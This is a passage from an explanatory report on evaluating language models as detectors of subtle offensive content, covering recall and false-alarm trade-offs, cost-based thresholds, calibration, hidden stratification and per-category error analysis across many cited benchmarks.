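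| Model and tier | Accepted by annotators | Flagged by model | Accepted texts missed: minimum | If flagged at the same rate | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, soft | 85 | 70 | 15 | 25 | 30 |
| GPT-5-mini, group disguised | 76 | 49 | 27 | 38 | 51 |
| GPT-5-mini, hostility disguised | 64 | 50 | 14 | 32 | 50 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, soft | 85 | 36 | 49 | 55 | 64 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, group disguised | 76 | 18 | 58 | 62 | 76 |
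| DeepSeek-V3.1, hostility disguised | 64 | 25 | 39 | 48 | 64 |

The true figures are probably between the minimum and the intermediate case, since a model should flag clearer texts more often. Even in the best case for GPT-5-mini, it would have found 83%, 65% and 78% of the accepted texts in the three tiers, compared with 92% of the overt posts.

The calculation also assumes that the checked texts represent the whole benchmark. With sampling error alone, the last minimum for GPT-5-mini could be anywhere from 10 to 18 points. A bigger problem is that people and models answered different questions. The annotators judged whether hostility was "inferable", while the models chose between "hateful" and "safe". Someone might infer a hostile position from the text about the religious garment and still consider the text acceptable political argument. The annotators also checked whether each argument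 led logically to its hostile conclusion, so they had presumably seen that conclusion, which would make it easier to find in the text. These last two problems suggest that ordinary readers would call fewer of these texts hateful, and that the models' real shortfall is smaller than the table shows.

Comparing the models with human annotators avoids some of these problems. On a balanced sample of 500 hateful and harmless texts, the annotators' majority label matched the intended label 85.7% of the time. On a similar mixed set, GPT-5-mini classified 72.6% of texts correctly and DeepSeek-V3.1 classified 62.3%. If the two sets were equally difficult, the annotators' majority outperformed GPT-5-mini by about 13 points and DeepSeek-V3.1 by about 23.

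Doubtful labels can thus account for at most about half of GPT-5-mini's apparent misses in the first two soft tiers and 72% in the last. If the model flagged accepted and rejected texts at the same rate, doubtful labels account for only 15%, 24% and 36% of its apparent misses in the three tiers. The upper limits for DeepSeek-V3.1 are lower, at 23%, 29% and 48%.

The labels are probably doubtful for different reasons in different tiers. Trained annotators had already approved the plain soft texts when Su and colleagues built the benchmark, but a later majority rejected 15% of them, which suggests that people do disagree about some. DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the disguised versions after that approval, and each kept the label of its plain version. When the three annotators checked these versions, their kappas of 0.75 and 0.67 imply that they were unanimous on roughly 87% of the texts with a disguised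 group and 77% of those with disguised hostility. All three therefore considered many of the rejected texts in those two tiers too mild or too vague to be soft hate, and a model that passed those texts as safe was right.

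## Would flagging more text solve the problem?

An operator can make a model flag more text by telling it to flag anything doubtful or by lowering its threshold, the score above which a text counts as offensive. Lowering the threshold adds flags without removing any, so recall and the false alarm rate both rise.

The number of extra false alarms depends on how well the model's scores separate offensive texts from harmless ones. Subtle offence, unlike slurs and threats, often looks just like harmless text. A model that flagged every question about pregnancy at work would catch "Did you get this job because you're pregnant?", but it would also flag a colleague's question about when the leave starts.

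### High recall is easy

The main tiers of the soft hate benchmark by Su and colleagues contain only texts meant to be hateful. A program that answered "hateful" every time would score 100% on every one of these tiers and beat GPT-5-mini by 30 to 51 points on the soft tiers.

One older model came close to flagging everything on a test that did include harmless text. In *Analysing Personal Attacks in U.S. Presidential Debates* (2025), HateBERT, a version of BERT trained further on abusive Reddit posts but not on debates, found 94.3% of the personal attacks. Only 15.9% of its flags were correct, and its accuracy was 21.1%. These figures imply that it also flagged about 92% of the harmless statements, so it could barely tell them from attacks.

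ALLaM-7B has the highest recall on the Arabic jokes that Sharshar and colleagues collected. Its accuracy shows what that recall cost:

- It classified 55.8% of the 1,000 jokes correctly, or 558.
- It found 92.0% of the 274 implicitly harmful jokes (252) and 98.3% of the 180 explicitly harmful ones (177).
- That leaves 558 − 252 − 177 = 129 correct answers on the 546 safe jokes, so it passed only about 24% of them.

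The model wrongly flagged the other 417 safe jokes. Probably few of them were borderline, because the annotation guidelines reserve "safe" for jokes with no sensitive theme. The same calculation gives other models' false alarm rates on the Arabic jokes.

| Model | Harmful jokes found (%) | Safe jokes flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Program that flags everything | 100 | 100 |
| ALLaM-7B | 94 | 76 |
| GPT-5.2 | 77 | 12 |
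| Jais-13B | 72 | 67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69 | 6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56 | 0 |

GPT-5.2 finds more harmful jokes than Jais and flags about a sixth as many safe ones, so a better model can reduce both kinds of error. Comparing GPT-5.2 with Gemini 3 Pro shows a trade-off. GPT-5.2 finds 95 more harmful jokes, but it also flags 63 safe ones, while Gemini 3 Pro flags none.

In English, ALLaM and GPT-5.2 both find 88% of the implicitly harmful jokes. But ALLaM flags 44% of the safe ones and GPT-5.2 flags 8%, so equal recall can hide a large difference in ability.

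### Models err in opposite directions

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) measured both kinds of error on the same texts, about 200 from each of seven existing tests. Roughly half the texts are harmful. Some concern offensive statements about groups, and others concern dangerous requests to chatbots or immoral actions, so the results cover more than offence. Each model had to either flag or not flag each text, and state its confidence.

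| Model | Recall (%) | False alarm rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 92.5 | 27.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92.3 | 84.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 91.3 | 18.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 89.8 | 40.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 80.6 | 9.7 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 79.2 | 16.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 75.1 | 5.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.9 | 15.1 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 45.9 | 9.8 |

Llama-3.1-8B flags nearly everything, including a sentence in which the writer calls coming out to their parents the hardest and most freeing thing they ever did. Mistral flagged that sentence too. OLMo-2-7B misses more than half of the harmful items, including a statement that [group] children should not be allowed in public schools.

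Hu observes that models with fewer false alarms tend to miss more. This is true of the group as a whole, but there are exceptions. GPT-5.4-mini has almost the same false alarm rate as OLMo but much higher recall. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to reason before answering, has 13 points lower recall than Llama-3.1-8B, but its false alarm rate is 68 points lower.

A model that flags too much on one test may flag too little on another. Llama-3.1-8B flagged fewer than 2% of the safe English jokes in Sharshar and colleagues' test and missed about two thirds of the harmful ones. The texts and the prompts both differed between the tests, so either could explain the reversal. When Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag", the direction of error reversed in four of 12 combinations of model and test, so the format of the question can matter. An operator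 therefore has to measure both error rates with its own prompt and kind of text.

Hu also tested four guard models, leaving out the items about immoral actions. All four had lower false alarm rates than the general models' average of 32.9%. But Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of the harmful items, and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%, partly because its policy covers only four types of harm.

### Who gets flagged by mistake

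An average false alarm rate doesn't show whose harmless texts the model flags. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested how well moderation systems and general models recognise reclaimed slurs, using 300 English posts, 100 for each of three slurs (one against Black people, one against gay men and one against women). At least five members of the community the slur targets had judged each post, assuming that its writer also belonged to that community. By majority vote, they judged that about 59% of the posts used the slur in a reclaimed sense and the rest used it to demean.

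The audit covered four general models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and WildLlama), four moderation systems (OpenAI's moderation service, Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard) and the older Perspective service. Their agreement with the community's labels ranged from a kappa of −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is chance. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post, even though it was one of the four guard models with below-average false alarm rates in Hu's test. A model can therefore raise fewer false alarms than average and still flag all harmless text of one kind.

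Agreement was worst for the slur against Black people. Nearly every system scored below zero, and the best, Llama 3.1, scored only 0.04. With 100 posts per slur, scores this close to zero can't be distinguished from chance, so no system showed any real ability to recognise reclaimed use of that word. Chance and Chang point out that Black users therefore bear a disproportionate share of the mistakes, although they can't establish the cause from their data.

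The comparison is somewhat unfair to the systems. The annotators assumed the writer belonged to the community, but the basic prompt didn't mention this, and an outsider's use of the same slur could well be an attack. WildGuard was also designed to screen requests to chatbots, not social media posts. Still, platforms reuse such systems, and a moderator often doesn't know who wrote a post either.

A second prompt stated the assumption and defined both uses. It helped GPT-4o, Gemma 2 and OpenAI's service identify reclaimed slurs, but made Llama 3.1 and WildLlama worse at it. ShieldGemma takes its policy as text, so Chance and Chang added a sentence to it saying that reclaimed language doesn't break the rules. The model's F1 for reclaimed posts rose from 0.45 to 0.64.

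Most of that change was probably a shift in threshold rather than better judgement. ShieldGemma's estimated probability of a violation fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed posts and 0.06 for demeaning ones, so the new sentence also made real attacks easier to miss. For the slur against Black people, the two drops were nearly equal, at 0.15 and 0.13. For the slur against women, the drop was larger for demeaning posts than for reclaimed ones.

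OpenAI's service shows why moving a threshold can't solve this problem. It gave high hate or harassment scores to many posts that used slurs in a reclaimed way, and scores near zero to many demeaning posts, especially those with the slur against women. A threshold low enough to catch the lowest-scoring demeaning posts would also flag more of the reclaimed uses.

People who write fiction or play a role also get flagged. For *AICompanionBench*, Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma (2026) asked 20 models to sort 2,123 conversations with the companion chatbot Replika into eight kinds of harm or "no harm". In one harmless conversation, the user plays someone being dragged away screaming by a man, and the chatbot narrates its own escape. Some models classified this as physical aggression.

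Mistral Medium 3 put 417 (90%) of the 465 harmless conversations into a harmful category. GPT-5.4 did so with 26%, Claude Opus 4.6 with 23% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 9%. These rates are probably higher than they would be on ordinary conversations, because the researchers selected conversations that at least four of six screening models had called unsafe, so most of the screeners had already misjudged the harmless ones.

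Qwen3-4B with reasoning on, a small model that was also one of the six screeners, had the lowest false alarm rate, at 3%. It was right about only 53% of all the conversations, which means it named the correct harm in roughly 41% of the harmful ones. It may have flagged some of the other harmful conversations under the wrong category, but its low false alarm rate doesn't show that it is reliable overall.

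Language models were already over-flagging in 2024, when *Don't Go To Extremes* found that Mixtral-8x7B and other models flagged harmless texts about sensitive groups. Mixtral's recall on *Latent Hatred* was 20 to 50 points higher than its precision, depending on the prompt.

### Setting a threshold when errors have different costs

The right balance between false alarms and missed offenses depends on what a flag does. A false alarm silences somebody if the flag deletes a post, but it is a minor annoyance if the flag only asks the writer to reconsider. The balance also depends on the kind of offense, because missing an insinuation does less harm than missing a threat.

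Suppose a model gives a text a probability *p* of being offensive, a miss costs *M* and a false alarm costs *F*. Passing the text has an expected cost of *p* × *M*, and flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*. Flagging is cheaper when

*p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

If deleting a harmless post does 1 unit of harm and leaving an offensive one up does 4, the threshold for deletion is 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 20%. For a post with a 30% chance of being offensive, leaving it up does 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 units of harm on average and deleting it does 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, so the operator should delete it. At 10%, the averages are 0.4 and 0.9, so the post should stay up. If the platform warns the writer instead, and an unnecessary warning does only 0.25 units of harm, the threshold falls to about 6%.

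Some models return only a yes or no, so the operator can't move the threshold and has to choose between models. Hu compares them by their average cost per text:

*R* = (1 − *π*) × false alarm rate + *π* × *λ* × miss rate

Here *π* is the share of texts that are harmful, *λ* is the cost of a miss relative to a false alarm, and the miss rate is 1 minus recall. The table applies this to 1,000 posts, 50 of them harmful, using the error rates Hu measured for two of the models. Costs are in units of one false alarm.

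| Choice | False alarms | Misses | Cost if a miss counts 1 | Cost if a miss counts 4 | Cost if a miss counts 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing | 0 | 50 | 50 | 200 | 1,000 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 92 | 10 | 102 | 131 | 286 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 177 | 4 | 181 | 194 | 264 |

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the operator does best by flagging nothing. GPT-5.4-mini becomes the best choice once a miss is more than about 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm, and Qwen2.5-32B takes over at about 16 times. These thresholds would change on a real platform, where the texts are different and both models would have different error rates.

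Few platforms could quantify this trade-off exactly, but each accepts one when it picks a system. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes compared seven moderation systems, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and concluded that the choice of system determines what counts as hate speech. So a platform that changes supplier may change its threshold without meaning to.

### Can a model's confidence send hard cases to people?

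A platform could act automatically when the model is confident and send the rest to human moderators. This works only if the model's confidence is lower when its answer is wrong.

Confidence also has to be calibrated if the operator wants to use the cost formula. A model is well calibrated when its stated probabilities match how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups answers into bins *b* by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

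ECE = Σ (*n*<sub>*b*</sub> ÷ *N*) × |accuracy<sub>*b*</sub> − confidence<sub>*b*</sub>|

When Hu measured confidence using the probabilities that models assigned to the two possible answers, all six general models in the main test were overconfident. Their calibration scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.37, where 0 is perfect. Llama-3.1-8B had the worst score, with an average confidence of about 90% but an accuracy of only 54%.

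An operator can correct much of this with temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of each answer by one constant fitted on labelled examples. For OLMo-2-7B the best constant was 2.7, which raises an estimated 5% chance of harm to about 25%. With a flagging threshold of 20%, the model would flag such a text only after the correction. Across the six models, the correction reduced calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. But Hu fitted it on a set where half the items were harmful, so a platform where offence is rare would have to fit it again on its own posts.

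Temperature scaling doesn't change how a model's answers rank by confidence, so it can't help choose the cases for human review. Hu tested that choice separately by removing the half of the items on which each model was least confident. The error rate fell from 13.6% on all items to 4.4% on the remaining half for Qwen2.5-32B, and from 17.3% to 8.4% for Gemma-2-9B. OLMo still got 24.7% of the remaining half wrong, down from about 32% on all items. Even if moderators read the half on which OLMo was least confident, they would never see those errors.

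Asking a model how sure it is has mixed results. In *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit*, Selvaganapathy and Nasim (2026) tested models on implicit and explicit hate speech and found overconfidence so widespread that they call self-reported certainty unreliable. All the models had serious trouble with irony. Performance also differed sharply between target groups, so a single threshold may protect some groups much better than others.

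In Hu's test, by contrast, the confidence that models stated on a scale of 1 to 10 was better calibrated than their answer probabilities. But it was worse at ranking the answers most likely to be wrong, and choosing which cases to send to people depends on that ranking. Models may also be overconfident partly because they are rating their own answers. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that six open models were up to 26% more confident in their own answers than in identical answers presented as a user's. Presenting the model's answer as the user's before asking about confidence reduced the overconfidence, though nobody appears to have tried this on offensive text.

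Some models give few uncertain scores, which leaves few borderline cases to send to people. In an additional test by Pihulski and Kocoń, three small models rated the probability that political tweets were offensive as above 95% or below 5% in 84% of cases. The verdicts leaned heavily towards "offensive". People often disagree about such tweets, so such frequent certainty is hard to justify.

Confidence also seems least useful where the offence is subtle. *Don't Go To Extremes* measured how often a model was more confident in a randomly chosen correct answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, so 50% is chance. With confidence taken from answer probabilities, GPT-3.5 scored 96% on ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements about groups, but only 67% on the tweets in *Latent Hatred*. Llama 2 and Mixtral showed similar drops. These models are old, and doubtful labels may explain part of the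 difference, since a confident, correct answer counts as a mistake when the gold label is wrong. But if newer models behave the same way, a platform that uses confidence to choose what people review will send them many of the easy mistakes and miss many of the insinuations that most need review.

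## How can a high accuracy score hide the failure?

People choosing a model usually start by comparing one number per model, most often accuracy. Accuracy is a weighted average. Suppose category *k* makes up a share *w*<sub>*k*</sub> of the texts in a test, and a model judges a share *a*<sub>*k*</sub> of that category correctly. Then

accuracy = Σ *w*<sub>*k*</sub> × *a*<sub>*k*</sub>

Each product is the share of all texts that are in the category and answered correctly, so the products add up to the overall accuracy.

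Failing on one category can lower a model's accuracy by no more than that category's share of the test. If subtle offence makes up 1% of a test, a model that misses all of it loses one percentage point. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo and two other systems detected less hate as it became more implicit. They say that high average scores on benchmarks had caused people to overlook the problem.

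### Two models with almost the same score

On the 2,000 English jokes that Sharshar and colleagues collected, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 84.5% and Qwen2.5-14B, a much smaller open model, scored 84.0%. The set has 917 safe jokes (45.85%), 802 implicitly harmful ones (40.1%) and 281 explicitly harmful ones (14.05%). With the published recall on each kind of harm, the formula gives the share of safe jokes that each model passed, as a similar calculation did for ALLaM on the Arabic jokes. For Gemini:

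0.845 = 0.4585 × *safe* + 0.401 × 0.764 + 0.1405 × 0.694

This gives 96% for the safe jokes. The same calculation gives 81% for Qwen, which found 82.8% of the implicit harm and 95.7% of the explicit harm. The errors, in numbers of jokes, are roughly as follows.

| Error | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Safe jokes flagged | 35 | 170 |
| Implicitly harmful jokes missed | 189 | 138 |
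| Explicitly harmful jokes missed | 86 | 12 |
| Total | 310 | 320 |

Gemini's and Qwen's error totals differ by only ten, but most of Gemini's errors are harmful jokes it missed, while more than half of Qwen's are false alarms. The researchers counted Gemini's blocked or empty answers as "harmful", but there were only three across all 3,000 English and Arabic jokes, too few to matter here.

### The same models on a different mix

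More than half of these jokes are harmful, a much larger share than a moderator sees. Suppose instead that 96% of the texts are safe, 3% are explicitly harmful and 1% are implicitly harmful, and that each model does as well within each category as before. The table adds GPT-5.2 and a program that always answers "safe". All figures are percentages.

| Model | Safe passed | Implicit found | Explicit found | Accuracy, original mix | Accuracy, new mix |
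|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 92.4 | 87.9 | 90.4 | 90.3 | 92.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.2 | 76.4 | 69.4 | 84.5 | 95.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 81.5 | 82.8 | 95.7 | 84.0 | 81.9 |
| Always "safe" | 100 | 0 | 0 | 45.9 | 96.0 |

The program that finds nothing is now the most accurate. Gemini comes second, 13 points ahead of Qwen and three points ahead of GPT-5.2, even though GPT-5.2 finds more of both kinds of harm than Gemini does. The models are the same, but safe texts now make up nearly the whole average, so ranking by accuracy is almost the same as ranking by false alarm rate.

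The new mix would also lower precision. On the original jokes, 96% of Gemini's flags were right, but on the new mix only 44% would be, because the same false alarm rate would apply to far more safe texts. Qwen's precision would fall from 85% to 17%.

The mix also affects which model an operator should prefer. On the original jokes, Qwen does less damage than Gemini if a miss is more than about 8% worse than a false alarm. On the new mix, a miss would have to be more than about 17 times as bad as a false alarm for Qwen to do less damage.

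The new mix is invented, but real ones can be even more lopsided. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used random samples of 20,000 tweets for each of eight languages and four English-speaking countries, all posted on 21 September 2022. Three annotators labelled every tweet. The share of hateful tweets was below 2% in every sample and averaged 0.7%, so a program that never flagged anything as hateful would be about 99.3% accurate on average. Offensive but not hateful tweets were between 2.5 and 19 times as common as hateful ones, which makes 4% a plausible figure for all offensive tweets, including hateful ones.

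Tonneau and colleagues therefore used average precision instead of accuracy. This measure ranks the texts by the model's score and averages the precision at each point in the list where another hateful text appears. It was 40% on existing academic datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets.

Part of that drop also comes from hate being rarer in the random tweets. A random ranking has an average precision about equal to the share of hateful texts, so any system will tend to score lower where hate is rarer. The random tweets were also harder in other ways. In an average sample, 32% of the 50 top-ranked tweets were offensive but not hateful. Political hate was more common than in the academic datasets for two thirds of the languages and countries, and it was over-represented among the misses in ten of the 12 samples. The 9.4% isn't an estimate for the strongest models, because the models tested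 were small general ones, specialised classifiers and Google's Perspective service.

### A model that always answers "safe"

Sharshar and colleagues also tested models on memes, and one of them behaved like the program in the table. LLaVA-NeXT, an open model from 2024 that reads images, found 0.0% of both the implicitly and the explicitly harmful English memes. Its accuracy was still 61.8%, exactly the share of English memes that are safe.

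The model also labelled every Arabic meme safe, so it missed all the harmful ones and its accuracy was 33.5%, again the share of memes that are safe. The 28-point difference in accuracy between the two languages comes entirely from the share of harmful memes in each set, but someone comparing only the scores would conclude that the model is much worse at Arabic.

Gemini 3 Pro scored 68.1% on the English memes, only six points more than LLaVA-NeXT. It found 61% of the explicit harm and 10.5% of the implicit harm. By the same calculation as for the jokes, it labeled about 98% of the safe memes as safe, and these account for most of its score.

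### Seven per cent of the hate, a third of the misses

*ParsHate*, the set of 10,000 Persian tweets, shows how small the subtle category can be in a dataset that wasn't built around it. About 31% of the tweets are hateful, and only 7% of those, or about 2% of the whole set, are implicitly hateful.

The researchers trained Llama 3 on 80% of the tweets and tested it on the rest. It scored 79 on their overall measure, a form of F1. Implicitly hateful tweets made up 7% of the hateful tweets but about 31% of the ones it missed. For GPT-5, which the researchers did not train on the tweets, they made up about 22% of the hateful tweets missed.

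These shares are enough to compare miss rates. If *H* is the number of hateful tweets and *M* the number missed, then Llama's miss rate is 0.31*M* ÷ 0.07*H* on implicit hate and 0.69*M* ÷ 0.93*H* on the rest. Dividing the first by the second cancels *M* and *H*:

(0.31 ÷ 0.07) ÷ (0.69 ÷ 0.93) ≈ 6

Llama was about six times as likely to miss an implicit tweet as an explicit one. For GPT-5, the same calculation with 0.22 and 0.78 gives a ratio of a little under four.

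The paper reports that Llama's recall on implicit hate was 3.7%, so it missed about 96% of those tweets. That is six times its miss rate on explicit hate, which must therefore have been about 16%, consistent with the reported explicit F1 of 84. The test portion probably contained about 43 implicit tweets, of which Llama would have found one or two. Finding all 43 would have raised its accuracy by only about two points.

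GPT-5's lower share is harder to interpret. *ParsHate* treats it as a sign that GPT-5 catches more of the implicit hate, but the share also falls if a model misses more of the explicit hate. GPT-5 did worse than Llama overall, with a score of 68, and its recall, averaged over the ten years of tweets, was also 68%. If its recall on all the hateful tweets together was similar, it missed about 32% of them. Implicit tweets made up 22% of those misses, which would be about 7% of all the hate, or as much implicit hate as the dataset contains. GPT-5 did catch at least one implicit tweet, which the paper quotes (it mocks a former president through the key he used as a campaign symbol). Still, it may have been nearly as bad as Llama at implicit hate and worse at explicit hate.

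### Why macro-F1 doesn't solve the problem

Researchers who know that accuracy favours the common label often report macro-F1 instead. On the new mix of jokes, macro-F1 shows that the program that always answers "safe" performs worse than the language models. It scores 0.49, compared with 0.76 for Gemini and 0.59 for Qwen.

Macro-F1 gives equal weight to the labels "harmful" and "safe", but not to the kinds of harm within a label. It pools subtle and explicit texts under "harmful", so the more common kind dominates that label's score. If a model classified every safe and explicitly offensive text correctly but never flagged subtle offence, its score would depend on how many subtle texts the test included.

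| Test | Subtle texts, as a share of the test | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Latent Hatred* | 26% | 74% | 0.56 |
| English jokes, original mix | 40% | 60% | 0.55 |
| English jokes, new mix | 1% | 99% | 0.93 |
| *ParsHate* | 2% | 98% | 0.97 |

Such a model would look nearly perfect by either measure on the Persian tweets. Its results on the original English jokes would reveal a problem, but macro-F1 alone wouldn't be enough to identify it. Gemini and Qwen make very different errors, yet their macro-F1 scores on those jokes are 0.845 and 0.838, almost as close as their accuracy scores.

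Recall on the "harmful" label has the same weakness. On the original jokes, where three quarters of the harm is implicit, Gemini finds 75% of all harm and Qwen finds 86%. If three quarters of the harm is explicit, as in the new mix, the figures become 71% and 92%, so Gemini appears to get worse and Qwen appears to get better.

Researchers also use the name "macro-F1" for two different formulas, as *Macro F1 and Macro F1* (2019) points out. One computes F1 for each label and averages the results, as in the figures above. The other averages precision and recall separately over the labels, then takes the harmonic mean of the two averages. The paper warns that the second formula can greatly overrate a model that strongly favours one answer, and that the two formulas can rank models differently. On the new mix of jokes, the second formula would raise Qwen from 0.59 to 0.70 but Gemini only from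 0.76 to 0.77. The "macro-F1" scores in *ParsHate* nearly all equal the harmonic mean of the precision and recall printed beside them, so they seem to follow the second formula or to be F1 for the hate label alone.

Few researchers explain their choice of measure. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, read 42 papers that set up shared competitions in language processing. Only 10.9% gave a sensible argument for their measure, and 23.8% included its formula.

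Averaging recall over safe, explicit and implicit texts would at least give a rare kind as much weight as a common one, but the average can still hide one low recall. Opitz gives the example of a 2017 contest that ranked systems by their average recall in sorting tweets into three sentiment classes. One of the two joint winners had recalls of 88%, 51% and 65%. A system with 70%, 64% and 67% came fifth, although it had the highest accuracy of the top eight and much more even recalls than either winner. The geometric mean, which is the cube root of the three recalls multiplied together, is lowered more by uneven recalls and drops to zero if any one of them is zero. All of these measures require labels showing which harmful texts are subtle, and many datasets have none.

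### Hidden stratification

Medical researchers described the same problem in 2019 and named it hidden stratification, meaning that data contains unrecognised subsets of cases (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*). A label such as "lung cancer" covers tumours that look different and carry different risks. Larger subsets can dominate accuracy, recall and similar measures, so a good overall result can hide a subset where the model does badly.

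One of their examples is a model that detects hip fractures on X-rays. It found 98.1% of 643 fractures overall but 90.0% of the 38 that a radiologist classed as subtle. The subtle fractures were 6% of the total and about four of the 12 misses. These proportions are similar to those for implicit hate in the Persian tweets, although this model still found most of the subtle cases. If it had missed all 38 subtle fractures, its overall recall would still have been about 93%.

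Their most worrying example concerns pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Doctors treat it by inserting a chest drain, and 80% of the cases in the test images already had one. The researchers measured how often the model gave a higher score to an X-ray with the condition than to one without it, where 50% is chance. It did so 94% of the time for patients with a drain and 77% for patients without one. The model did worst on untreated patients, who are the ones in danger, apparently because it had learned to recognise the drain. The drain is a surface cue, much like profanity in a hateful post.

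Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found the problem in subsets that were rare, had unreliable labels, differed from other cases only in subtle features, or lacked a misleading cue that the model relied on. Subtle offence can have all four of these properties, so the medical work gives good reason to expect a hidden failure there, though it can't show how large it is.

Training can cause the weakness that an accuracy score then hides. *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020), a paper on classification in general, notes that developers usually train models to do well on average. Improving on a common kind of text can reduce a model's average error much more than improving on a rare kind. The paper shows that, under its assumptions about how data are generated, standard training can lead to arbitrarily poor results on an under-represented subclass.

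Breaking results down by the available information may not reveal the failure. In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) first divided chest X-rays by recorded attributes such as age, sex and other illnesses, and found no group with very low accuracy. They then used an algorithm to group the images by appearance and by the model's predictions. Most of these groups had an accuracy of around 90%, but some were below 60%.

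On photographs of skin lesions, the algorithm found a group of 738 images where the model was right only 5% of the time. All but 17 of the lesions were benign, so the model must have called nearly all of them malignant. The algorithm sorts images partly by the model's predictions, so it tends to put false alarms together. The group is still useful if its images share a visible feature that explains the errors. For offensive text, the equivalent of age and sex would be the platform, the date or the target group, and breaking the results down by any of these could leave subtle and explicit offence mixed together.

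*Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* describes checking a system's results on subsets of the data as an important requirement for clinical approval by the US Food and Drug Administration. But the problem persists. *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes*, a review of AI in cancer pathology, lists it among the main ways such systems fail and asks researchers to report results for each subgroup with confidence intervals. Social media platforms publish much less. Tonneau and colleagues observe that the platforms' transparency reports leave out detailed performance figures or present them in ways that can mislead.

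### When one number is the right one

Accuracy estimates how often the model will be right on texts like those in the test. It is the right measure if the test is a random sample of the texts the model will face and all errors do about the same harm. If some errors do more harm than others, the average harm per text is a better measure, and it is also a single number. An operator who has to pick one model needs a single number like these, because results by category don't show how much each category matters.

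A random sample contains very little subtle offence. Only 31 of the 20,000 Kenyan tweets in *HateDay* were hateful in any way. To measure recall, researchers have to add more subtle texts to the test, and its overall accuracy then no longer predicts accuracy on the platform. They can still apply the formula by measuring recall for each category on the expanded test, estimating that category's share from a random sample, and multiplying the two. Opitz recommends reporting recall for each class partly because recall, unlike precision, can carry over to a new mix of texts.

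Like the example with the changed mix of jokes, this method assumes that texts of a given kind are equally hard in both places. That assumption is often doubtful. In *HateDay*, systems did better in languages and countries where the targets of real hate more closely matched the groups that academic datasets focus on (a correlation of 0.76 across the 12 samples). Recall measured on one set of targeted groups may therefore be too high an estimate for another.

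An aggregate score also does little harm when a model is about equally good at every category, since the average of similar numbers hardly depends on the weights. GPT-5.2 comes close to this on the English jokes. It gets between 88% and 92% of each category right, and its overall accuracy only moves from 90.3% to 92.3% when the mix of categories changes drastically. But someone has to check the categories at least once to know that a model is this consistent.

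Sometimes a category has too few examples for a reliable score of its own. With 43 implicit tweets, a measured recall of 50% would have a margin of error of about 15 points either way. Those tweets were enough to show that Llama 3 fails on implicit Persian hate, because its score of 3.7% is so low. They would not be enough to choose between two models that found 45% and 55%. For that choice, the score on all the hate together would be safer to use, even though it mostly measures explicit hate.

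## How is an error analysis by category done?

Per-category error analysis means counting and reading a model's errors separately for each kind of text. A researcher chooses the categories, labels the texts, and adds harmless texts that resemble the offensive ones. The researcher then calculates recall and the false alarm rate for each category and reads some of the errors. The researcher has to choose the categories before seeing the results, because someone who chooses them afterwards can find a category in which almost any model looks weak.

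### Choosing and labelling the categories

Categories can come from earlier research or from people who deal with abuse. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) used both. The researchers reviewed published studies and interviewed 21 employees of 16 organisations, most of which monitor and report online hate. One interviewee complained that moderation systems flag people who quote a hateful post to criticise it, so the researchers gave such posts their own tests. They started with 59 candidate categories and kept 29.

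A model's past errors are another good source of ideas for categories. ElSherief and colleagues read 100 tweets that a model had missed, and their analysis suggests that implied links between statements cause errors. Testing this requires new texts, because a model had already failed on all of these.

Palmer and colleagues found out how not to label the texts. They first asked annotators to choose from a list of offensive and harmless categories, and the annotators were confused and agreed poorly. The researchers then switched to four yes-or-no questions:

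- Is the text offensive?
- Does it contain a slur?
- Does it use an adjective as a noun for people, such as "a poor" for a poor person?
- Does it distance the writer from a group, for example through a back-handed compliment?

The answers determine which of ten categories a text belongs to. The table shows how many of the 2,016 texts in the COLD dataset are in each.

| Feature | Offensive texts | Harmless texts |
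|---|---|---|
| Slur (reclaimed, if harmless) | 620 | 392 |
| Adjective used as a noun | 201 | 141 |
| Distancing | 19 | 6 |
| Adjective used as a noun, and distancing | 31 | 0 |
| None of these | 81 | 525 |

Separate questions also allow a text to have several labels, which is often necessary for subtle offence. A text with two labels counts in two categories, so the category sizes add up to more than the number of texts. The formula that splits accuracy into categories then no longer applies, because it requires every text to be in exactly one category.

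Palmer and colleagues put every text with a slur in the slur category, whatever else it contained. That rule suits a study of subtle offence. If texts with slurs also counted under distancing, a model could detect the offence from the slur alone and appear to recognise distancing.

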